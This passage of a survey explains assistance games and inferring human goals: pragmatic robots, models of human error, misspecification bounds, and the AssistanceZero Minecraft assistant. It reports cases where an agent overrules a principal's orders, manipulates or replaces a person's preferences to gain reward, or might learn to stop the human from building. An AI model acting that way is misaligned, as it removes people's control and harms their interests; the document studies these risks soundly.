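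Lazarski and Fisac call 2b / (1 + b) an inference ceiling. Nora can't raise it by being more rational, because the calculation already assumes that she never errs. When b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below ½ and the literal robot builds the tall shape. For any two goals, if an action is one of k best actions for the true goal and one of m for the other, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

The ceiling also depends on how the designer counts actions. Lazarski and Fisac treat all four sides of the stack as one move. If the robot counted them separately, a human acting alone who wanted the tall shape would have five equally good moves, and the ceiling for the same prior would be 0.29.

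The next step is a teaching human, who predicts how the literal robot will respond to each move. If that robot always took its best action, she would have no reason to prefer either move when she wants the low shape, because both would earn 0. Lazarski and Fisac therefore have her assume that the robot follows the Boltzmann model and sometimes takes the less promising action. If the robot's β is 1, her moves are worth:

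| Her move | Chance that the literal robot chooses the side | Value if she wants the low shape | Value if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Her best move is now the side if she wants the low shape and the top if she wants the tall one. A human acting alone who wanted the tall shape would have been indifferent between the two moves.

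The pragmatic robot assumes that Nora is this teaching human and repeats her calculation. When she places her block at the side, it concludes that she wants the low shape. It is certain of this with any nonzero prior, even one of 0.25 or lower. It adds the last block at the side, and they earn 2. If she had placed her block on top, it would have completed the tall shape, also for 2.

The robot can be this certain only if it assumes that Nora never errs. If it assumes her β is 5, the same move raises its belief from 0.25 to 0.86, which is still enough for it to build the right shape. If it assumes β = 1, its belief rises only to 0.40, and it builds the wrong shape, as the literal robot does.

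The hierarchy also gives Nora and the robot a way to choose among possible codes. Both start from the solitary human, so they can arrive at the same code without discussing it. Lazarski and Fisac compare this to a focal point, an option people settle on because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting whose time nobody has set.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

In most assistance games, one round of this reasoning doesn't give the best pair of policies. Lazarski and Fisac prove that it does under three conditions:

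- The teaching human's best actions for each goal are different from her best actions for every other goal.
- Teaching costs nothing. Each of these actions, followed by the robot's best response, earns as much as the pair could earn if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- Both players are fully rational, which means that their β values grow without limit.

Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable if it meets the first two conditions in the limit of full rationality. Their proof is short because no pair can do better than one whose robot already knows the goal, and under these conditions the teaching human and the pragmatic robot do exactly as well. In the block game, this pair earns the maximum of 2 for either shape.

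The first condition requires at least as many human actions as goals. With only two moves, Nora couldn't indicate which of three shapes she meant. The office-supplies game fails this condition because it has three actions for infinitely many values of θ. If one action is best for several goals, the robot learns only part of what it needs. Lazarski and Fisac leave such games to future work.

Their algorithm checks the first two conditions and reports when a game fails them. Its running time is proportional to |Θ| · |A^H| · |A^R|, which is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 in the block game. It runs about as fast as planning for a robot that knows the goal. They tested it only in simulation, with no human participants, on the two shapes from this one position, using a range of priors and β values.

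*One Step to Alignment*, Lazarski's (2026) undergraduate thesis on the same result, calls the robot "corrigible by design". This means only that Nora can steer the robot to any goal on its list with one action. The theorem doesn't cover a goal missing from the list or a robot that could disable its off switch.

A robot may not need to work through the hierarchy explicitly to be pragmatic. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), a simulated learner practises inferring its own goals from its behaviour. This changes how it acts and makes it better at inferring a teacher's goal from a demonstration. The teachers are also simulated, and are trained to give demonstrations that distinguish between goals.

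### When the robot expects teaching and gets none

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse, taking a teaching human literally or reading lessons into the actions of someone who isn't teaching. The block game shows the difference. If Nora wants the low shape in a quarter of games, as the robot believes, she gets the shape she wants this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
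|---|---|---|
| Nora teaches | 75% | 100% |
| Nora doesn't teach | 75% | 62.5% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right in 75% of games. The pragmatic robot makes a mistake when Nora wants the tall shape, isn't teaching, and happens to start at the side, because it interprets this as a request for the low shape. The pragmatic robot is still the better choice if she teaches in more than a third of games.

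Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in every game with a shared payoff. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ the teaching human and the pragmatic robot. If U is their average payoff, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the last because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle one holds because a teaching human, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human does, even if she doesn't teach perfectly. So a pragmatic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a teaching human.

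They then tested both robots on recorded human behaviour from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty people steered through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Every point earned the participant two cents. One group played only for themselves. The other group knew that a learner would see their demonstration and then play on another grid, and that they would also receive the learner's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan measured how often each robot inferred the right reward function.

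As the theorem implies, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when both were paired with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, but the theory had predicted that the pragmatic robot would do clearly better.

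Differences in how people teach may partly explain why the pragmatic robot lost its lead with real participants. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who played for themselves, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the teaching model 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy barely changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead in that simulation, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways that reduced its accuracy more.

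A mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted the demonstrations far better than either did alone, but a pragmatic robot that used the mixture was no better at inferring rewards. Milli and Dragan explain that predicting behaviour and inferring goals are different tasks. If people take an action only when they have a particular goal, seeing the action reveals that goal, however badly the robot predicts how often they take it. The robot needs accurate probabilities only for actions that fit several goals, and a model can get better at predicting behaviour overall while getting worse at predicting these actions.

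These results seem to conflict with the simulations by Malik and colleagues, in which pragmatic and literal robots did about equally well whether or not the human taught. But the simulated humans followed formulas, so they couldn't depart from the models in unexpected ways. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to keep robots simple and make them easier to teach.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do, however accurate the robot's model of them is, and so give people more control over the outcome. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about average payoffs. In the block game, if Nora doesn't teach, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape more often than the literal one does. But whenever the pragmatic robot does, she could have got the tall shape she wanted by placing her block on top. When the literal robot builds the wrong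 shape, neither of her moves could have prevented it.

The pragmatic robot's advantage therefore depends on whether Nora learns how it interprets her moves. Lazarski and Fisac haven't tested this with people. Milli and Dragan can't answer the question from their data either, because they ran both robots on recordings, so the participants never saw how a robot would respond.

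## Principals who make mistakes

The Boltzmann model treats a person's mistakes as random and independent, so an agent that watches her for long enough can average them out. But many human errors follow a pattern. People give too much weight to the near future, overestimate their control over chance events, and take the same slow route to work every day. Watching for longer doesn't average these errors out, and an agent that treats them as random can become confident of the wrong goal.

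### A short-sighted principal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate a human who walks across a small grid of ice and holes, with one prize nearby and another farther away. If she plans no more than four moves ahead, she doesn't consider the far prize and walks to the near one, whatever the far one is worth. An agent that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the far prize can't be worth much more than the near one.

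Suppose the near prize is worth 1, and the agent considers it equally likely that the far prize is worth 4 or nothing. It then sees her walk to the near prize:

| Agent's model of her | Chance of this walk if the far prize is worth 4 | Chance if it is worth 0 | New belief that it is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 5% | 73% | 6% |
| Plans four moves ahead | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the far prize is worth 4, the first agent would have done better to ignore her. A second identical walk lowers its belief to 0.4%.

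Chan and colleagues wanted to cover many kinds of irrationality, so they changed the parts of the calculation that a rational planner performs one at a time:

| What they changed | How the human then behaves |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Makes Boltzmann errors |
| Probabilities of events | Overestimates her control over chance, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| Size of rewards | Weighs losses differently from gains and is less sensitive to large amounts |
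| Adding up of rewards | Judges an experience by its best moment |
| Weight of the future | Discounts too steeply, plans only a few steps ahead, or discounts the near future more steeply than the far future |

In the first test, the agent knew exactly which irrationality the human had and how strong it was. In 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, the agent watched 30 actions. For every kind of irrationality except the distorted view of gains and losses, there was some strength at which the agent learned more than it did from a perfectly rational human. It learned the most from a human with a certain degree of optimism.

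Irrationality can help the agent learn what the human values, because a rational human often acts the same way under many different goals. On another grid, the far prize is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational human always goes around the hole to the far prize, so the agent learns nothing about the near one. A human who plans only five moves ahead takes the near prize whenever it is worth something, so the agent can infer its value.

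Chan and colleagues found the same effect with a simulated driver who must merge into traffic and has one of four reward functions. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two cars whichever reward function she has, so the agent gives the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. If she plans only three steps ahead and cares enough about speed, she leaves the road to overtake, and the agent typically gives the true reward function a probability of 50%.

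Random errors can help an agent learn a principal's preferences. A perfectly rational Nora takes the connecting flight whether an hour is worth €10 or €20 to her. With Boltzmann errors at β = 1, she takes it 73% of the time at €10 and 62% at €20, so an agent that sees enough bookings can infer which value is hers.

These gains depend on the agent having the right model of the human's errors. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality for humans with other biases, it could do worse than an agent that learned nothing and kept its prior. The loss from this assumption was far greater than the differences between kinds of irrationality. But the model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, an agent that knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an agent that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

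All of these humans were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that with real people, they would have no independent record of the true reward function to check the agent against. They would have to infer it from what people did or said, using some assumption about human biases, and such assumptions were what they were trying to test.

### Opposite goals and the same behaviour

An agent that doesn't know Nora's biases might try to learn both her biases and her goal from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which includes all the person's biases and turns a reward function into behaviour. The agent sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

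Suppose Nora takes the connecting flight on 73% of her trips. Two hypotheses explain this equally well:

| | Thrifty and usually right | Hurried and usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting flight is worth | €100 more to her than the direct one | €100 less |
| How she chooses | The better flight is 2.7 times as likely | The worse flight is 2.7 times as likely |
| Chance that she takes the connecting flight | 73% | 73% |
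| Flight the agent should book | Connecting | Direct |

If the agent starts at 50% for each hypothesis, it will still be at 50% after a thousand bookings. It has no reason to prefer either flight, since each is €100 better under one hypothesis and €100 worse under the other. Asking Nora doesn't help either, because her answer is another piece of behaviour. If she reliably picks what is worse for her, she would also ask for the wrong flight.

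By Theorem 1, for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy is enough to prove this. Whatever the agent then does, under some reward function consistent with everything it has seen, it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows what a person would do in every situation, and it still can't separate her goal from her biases. This problem differs from the usual ambiguity in IRL, where several reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. If the person never errs, an agent can remove most of that ambiguity by watching her in enough different environments.

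### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the hurried Nora is practically as simple as the thrifty one, because her program differs only by two minus signs, one in front of the reward function and one in front of the planner.

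Three absurd explanations are among the simplest of all:

- Nora wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst action.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three explanations above consists of that description plus a few extra lines.

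An explanation that people would accept is probably longer, since it must also include the strength of each bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgements. The results about the minus signs and the absurd explanations are proven, but this part of the argument is a conjecture.

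The proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the single character "0" and every other answer is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages that can express simple operations, such as adding a minus sign, in a short program. Simplicity still doesn't identify the right answer if it takes into account a program's running time as well as its length.

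### Assumptions the agent needs

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

One such assumption, Boltzmann rationality, excludes the Nora who is usually wrong, because β can't be negative. Other researchers build in particular biases that psychologists have documented. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists models of people who discount the near future more steeply than the far future and of people who are sensitive to risk. A third approach is to learn how people plan before inferring their goals. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested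 this in 2019 and reported that it was difficult in practice.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her hand is so strong that only one unlikely pair of cards would let him win. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. Her call fits two opposite goals. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because of his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. With a human Alice, somebody would first have to establish which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that also requires assumptions.

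### What a slightly wrong model costs

Any assumption about people will be at least slightly wrong. Better psychology will gradually improve agents if small errors in their models of people lead to only small errors in the goals they infer, but any realistic amount of psychology may be insufficient if small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred goal.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that both can happen. The worst case requires actions that can take any value in a range, such as the position of a throttle. Suppose the agent records a throttle setting of 0.473. Its model may be almost right about how the person uses the throttle and still miss that, when pursuing some unrelated goal, she strongly favours a tiny band around 0.473. The band is so narrow that it hardly affects any measure of how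 well the model fits her, but it contains all of the agent's data. Hong and colleagues prove that for any recorded data and any assumed model, there could be a person whose goal the agent gets badly wrong even though the model's error about her is arbitrarily small. They consider such people unlikely, because the proof requires the model's errors to fall exactly on the recorded data.

For better-behaved people, the error in the inferred goal stays in proportion to the error in the model:

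E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here θ̂ is the inferred reward parameter, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The bound assumes that the data would identify a single θ if the model were right. It also requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least c. So once raising θ has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues think that many natural biases meet this condition, though they give a simple navigation task that violates it.

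Nora's flights meet this condition if an hour is worth between €10 and €50 to her. Suppose she is hurried (θ = 50) and the agent's model predicts that she will take the direct flight 73% of the time, but she takes it only 70%. After many bookings, the agent infers that θ is about 47. The bound allows an error of slightly over €3 an hour, so it is nearly exact here.

Hong and colleagues show that, for a person who is too short-sighted, D is at most proportional to the error in the assumed discount factor. But the multiplier grows quickly with patience. It includes a factor of roughly 100 when both discount factors are near 0.9, and roughly 10,000 when they are near 0.99, so the guarantee may be too weak to use for long-term plans.

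The researchers also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game where players land a spacecraft on a pad. The ten people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and treated it as the true human. As they shifted the agent's model of the player from near-perfect towards this imitation, the agent's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved. This evidence is encouraging because it comes from real mistakes, but the agent had only one number to infer.

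Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Hong and colleagues measure the error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Skalse and Abate object to this measure because a reward function and its opposite are close together if all their values are tiny. They instead compare how two reward functions rank all policies. This distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs.

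By this measure, an agent whose assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount has no guarantee of an error below 0.5. The same is true if it is slightly wrong about how likely the person thinks her actions are to lead to each next state. These results cover perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality and most other models in use.

Suppose the agent assumes that thrifty Nora's discount factor is 0.90 when it is really 0.91. The connecting flight has two legs, one time step apart. An altered version of her true reward function adds €18,000 to the first leg and subtracts €20,000 from the second. At a discount factor of 0.90, the €20,000 is discounted to €18,000 and the changes cancel out. The altered function therefore predicts the same bookings as the true one, and the agent can't tell them apart. At 0.91, the €20,000 is discounted to €18,200, so the altered function undervalues the connecting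 flight by €200, which is enough to reverse Nora's €100 preference for it.

No traveller has rewards like these. If the agent could rule out any adjustment above €1,000, the distortion in this example would be at most €10. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions might avoid some of their negative results, since a single strange reward function can defeat a guarantee that has to hold for every reward function. But whoever sets the restriction must be sure that it doesn't exclude the person's true reward function.

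The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that a single goal can be identified from the data, while Skalse and Abate's counterexamples involve goals that can't be told apart using the data. An agent with a few well-chosen unknowns, like the value of Nora's time, is closer to the first case, and one that has to learn everything a person cares about is closer to the second.

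Assuming the wrong β is a common error, but it is harmless by Skalse and Abate's measure, which compares only rankings. If the agent assumes β = 3 and Nora's β is 1, it sees her choose the better flight 73% of the time and concludes that this flight is worth €33 more to her than the other, when the true difference is €100. This is an error by the numerical distance that Hong and colleagues use, but the agent still ranks the flights correctly. The correct ranking is guaranteed only once the agent knows how often she makes each choice, which takes many bookings.

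### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model also treats each decision as a fresh draw. If Nora walks the long way to work on Monday, the model doesn't make her any more likely to do so on Tuesday, provided that the agent already knows what she wants. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose that the agent should expect people to choose whole policies in this way instead of single actions. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, then

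P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

A person is still more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but she sticks to whichever one she has. The agent therefore learns more about her policy from each action she takes.

In their example, a commuter can take route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but she takes A four days in a row. Suppose A costs her 1 more than B, C costs her 2 more, and β = 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that she has a usual route, which she takes on 90% of days, and that J is her average daily reward. The chance that she takes route A the next day is then:

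| Agent's model | Before watching her | After one day on A | After four days on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Distribution over policies | 28% | 79% | 90% |

Laidlaw and Dragan tried the model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. It predicted people's actions far better than Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as a model trained to imitate people, which needed far more data from the same kitchen. It adapted to each player within an episode of under three minutes. A program that planned with it also worked better with a simulated partner than a program that assumed Boltzmann rationality did.

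In these tests the agent already knew the goal, so it could treat the commuter's detour as a habit. If it didn't know her goal, it might equally conclude that she likes the shops on route A, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies again. Laidlaw and Dragan hope their model will also make inferred goals more accurate, but predicting what she will do more accurately doesn't show whether she would be glad if an agent sent her along route B.

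### Obeying or inferring

An agent that expects its principal to make mistakes has to decide how to respond to an order that looks like a mistake. In the off-switch game, the agent makes this choice only once. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a principal who gives a series of orders, from which the agent can learn what she wants. In each round, the agent sees her order and either follows it or does something else.

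"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that an agent with a correct model does at least as well on average by acting on its best estimate of a person's goal as by always obeying her. The two approaches do equally well if she never errs, because her order is then always the best action, but acting on the estimate does better if she sometimes errs. Over time, the agent comes to follow only the orders that are right. The less rational she is, the more the agent eventually gains over obeying, though it also takes longer to learn from her.

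Suppose Nora is thrifty and orders a flight every month. She orders the wrong one 10% of the time, and each mistake costs her €100. Once the agent has learned that she is thrifty, it can always book the connecting flight and save her €10 per trip on average.

But the agent knows only about fares and hours. On some trips, the connecting flight lands after the last train, which makes the direct flight €100 better for her. Nora takes the trains into account and still errs 10% of the time. Her average loss per trip is then:

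| Share of trips on which the train matters | Agent obeys | Agent infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €10 | €0 |
| 10% | €10 | €10 |
| 20% | €10 | €20 |

In the last row, Nora orders the direct flight on 26% of her trips. The agent can't represent the train, so it treats all of these orders as mistakes and overrules them. In this example, inferring is better only if the missing feature matters less often than she makes mistakes.

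Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. Agents that lacked some of the features obeyed too little and could do worse than an agent that always obeyed. Agents with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but they still did better than an agent that always obeyed, and they eventually learned to ignore the extra features. Designers should therefore give an agent too many features rather than too few.

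An agent can also check for missing features. Milli and colleagues use an agent that picks the goal under which the principal's orders are most likely, without any prior. This agent will follow a first order as long as some goal would make that order the best choice, which should nearly always be true if its list of features is complete. But Nora might order a flight that is both slower and more expensive because it lands near her mother's house. An agent that considers only her dislike of cost and travel time can't explain that order.

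The agent therefore obeys all of the first ten orders. For each one, it works out whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it would often have refused, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check made agents with missing features more useful and did not make the others less useful in the long run. The agent also acts the same way whatever value of β it assumes. An agent that averages over all possible goals would be optimal with a perfect model, but it has neither advantage.

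The simulations don't include how people react to an agent that disobeys. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark, adds these reactions.

In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate heavier than the robot's rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse and explain why, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. People then rate each response for qualities such as appropriateness, safety and trust.

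### Preferences that change

Suppose Nora takes a demanding new job and her goal changes from thrifty to hurried. Her agent assumes that θ never changes and that β = 1, and it has seen ten more connecting bookings than direct ones. Each direct booking reduces that difference by one, but she still takes the worse flight 27% of the time, so the agent needs about 22 more bookings on average before it considers the two goals equally likely again. An agent that allowed for change would give less weight to old bookings.

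The case is harder when the agent can itself change the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. Their model has an agent that can either leave a person alone or make her pursue a new goal. Her behaviour afterwards fits at least two explanations. She may be rational and truly want the new thing in her new situation, or her old goal may still be the right one and the agent has overridden it.

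An agent can have a reason to interfere even if it thinks the first explanation is very unlikely. Suppose serving Nora's present goal is worth 10. The agent could instead give her a new goal that is very easy to satisfy. The result would be worth 200 if the new goal counted as truly hers, but only 9 by her old goal. If the agent gives the new goal a 1% chance of being genuine, interfering has an expected value of 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91, so it interferes. With the other numbers unchanged, it would leave her alone only if the new goal could be worth no more than 109.

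If the principal makes mistakes, the agent gains even without a new goal, by taking over her decisions and making her pursue her own goal perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of Milli and colleagues' argument that an agent shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an agent overrides a person's goal when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that goal badly. This definition covers manipulative advertisements. But because it has no neutral starting point, it also applies to an agent that leaves an imperfect person unchanged when it could have made her more rational. They acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination, which would be needed to distinguish manipulating a person from leaving her as she is.

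## An assistant trained to play the game in Minecraft

Most of the games so far have only a few possible goals, such as Nora's two travel preferences or the four recipes in the kitchen. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and then tested it with human players.

### The building task

In the video game Minecraft, players build things out of blocks. In the researchers' version, a human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each position holds one of ten block types, counting air. The human sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house but the assistant doesn't, so the blueprint is the reward parameter θ. The houses come from an earlier study in which people built whatever house they liked, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

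At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions in total, though only a small share are valid at any moment. Both players receive a reward of 1 when an action brings the grid one block closer to the blueprint, and -1 when it takes the grid one block further away.

If someone places a wrong block and then breaks it, the two rewards cancel out, so the main effect of a mistake is delay. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so a correct block counts only about half as much if it comes 14 steps later.

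### Learning first or helping at once

An agent can help a person whose goal is hidden in two ways. In reward learning, the agent first infers a reward function from her behaviour, answers or ratings, and then acts on it. In an assistance game, the agent learns while it acts, so it can start on the parts of the task it is sure of and plan around what it expects to find out.

Suppose Nora is building a house with an agent that digs or lays one block per step. Her outline shows the agent where to dig out 20 blocks for the foundation. The agent will also lay 20 roof blocks, but it won't know whether she wants wood or stone until she starts the roof, after 30 steps of work on the walls. An agent that has to know the whole goal before acting waits 30 steps, digs for 20 and works on the roof for 20, so it finishes after 70. An assistant digs for the first 20 steps, waits 10 for her to start the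 roof and works on it for 20, so it finishes after 50.

The assistant waits because placing a roof block by guessing has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and a wrong block takes another action to remove. If the assistant were 90% sure that she wanted wood, the expected reward would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and it should start on the roof immediately.

The Minecraft assistant can't ask questions. If it could, it would avoid most of the 10-step wait by asking about the roof once the foundation was finished. Asking about furniture that Nora will place herself wouldn't help, however unsure the assistant was, because no answer would change what it does. An agent that only aims to learn an accurate reward function has as much reason to ask about the furniture as about the roof.

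Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the paper showed that an assistant can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward-learning algorithms. But the assistant has to predict how the person will act while they work together, and planning with such predictions is much harder than acting on a known reward function.

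### Joining prediction to search

If the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant means solving a POMDP with a single actor. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. PPO worked well when the assistant could see the blueprint but failed when it couldn't.

They think the reward was too noisy to learn from, because it depends partly on what the human does and because even a sensible guess by the assistant is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places or breaks are mistakes, so it learns to do almost nothing.

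PPO did slightly better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and gave it extra credit for choosing the right type. They warn that an assistant trained this way is no longer playing an assistance game. It might learn to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own method extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which tries out possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows which position each move leads to and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither, since the next state depends on the human's action and the reward depends on her hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore has a network that predicts both. The network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

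- how promising each assistant action looks;
- how much reward is still to come;
- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house;
- the probability of each action that the human might take next.

The search then repeats these steps, 100 times per decision in training and 20 times in testing:

1. It picks an assistant action that has done well in earlier simulations, or one that the network favours and the search has seldom tried.
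2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the resulting grid and estimates the reward.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't tried before. The network estimates the value of that situation, and the search uses this estimate to update the values of the actions that led there.

The estimated reward is an average over possible goals:

R̂ = Σ R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) · p̂(θ | h′)

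Here p̂ is the network's predicted distribution over θ after the simulated history h′. No computer could add up 10⁴⁰⁰ terms, but the reward counts blocks one position at a time, so a separate prediction for each position is enough. If the network gives stone a probability of 80% at some position, placing a stone block there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The predicted distribution also changes after each simulated human action, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting.

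During training, the simulator knows the blueprint, so the researchers can correct the network's predictions of the house as well as its predictions of the human's actions. They compared the methods over 1,000 games on new houses, with a simulated human who imitates recorded players:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
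| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the changed rewards | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's lead over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the test. In a smaller experiment, a version of the assistant whose network had no memory of earlier steps didn't help the human at all, presumably because the current grid doesn't show the order of the human's actions.

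### Where the human model comes from

The assistant needs a simulated human to practise with, so Laidlaw and colleagues built eight of them. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. The person worked alone in nine sessions and, in the other nine, had help from an experienced player who could not see the blueprint.

Two of the simulated humans don't use these recordings. They simply learned to build houses as well as possible, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero, and the PPO version approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three others imitate the recorded players. The last three use a method called piKL, which starts from an imitation model and adds tree search, so that the simulated human makes progress but still acts like a person. The best version of each kind compares with real players as follows, where a lower prediction error is better:

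| Human model | Error in predicting people who build alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models build faster than people and predict them badly. The imitation model predicts people best, but it builds more slowly than they do, apparently because its small errors add up. The piKL model comes close to people on both measures, partly because the researchers tuned it to match human speed.

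When the researchers paired each assistant with all eight human models, the assistants trained with PPO and AlphaZero human models did worst overall, and those trained with piKL models did best. This result is stronger evidence than the small simulations in the previous section against assuming near-optimal human behaviour, because the better models here come from recordings of people.

The piKL human model plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so it doesn't account for what its actions will teach the assistant. It can still learn habits from the sessions with a human helper, in which people may have tried to make their intentions clear.

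### Tests against imitation and with real players

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared their assistant with two others, which they trained roughly as developers train language models. The first learned to predict the next action in 10,000 simulated building sessions without seeing the blueprints. It works like an autocomplete tool, acting only when it can predict the human's next action with high confidence. For the second, they trained this model further to imitate the human helper in their recordings, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.

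With the piKL human, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the human's work by 27%. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but it had only nine sessions with one helper to imitate. AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps in the simulator, so some of its lead may come from practice rather than from the assistance game itself.

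Sixteen people then played with the assistants. Each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four, in varying order, were alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The researchers didn't say which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the players rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

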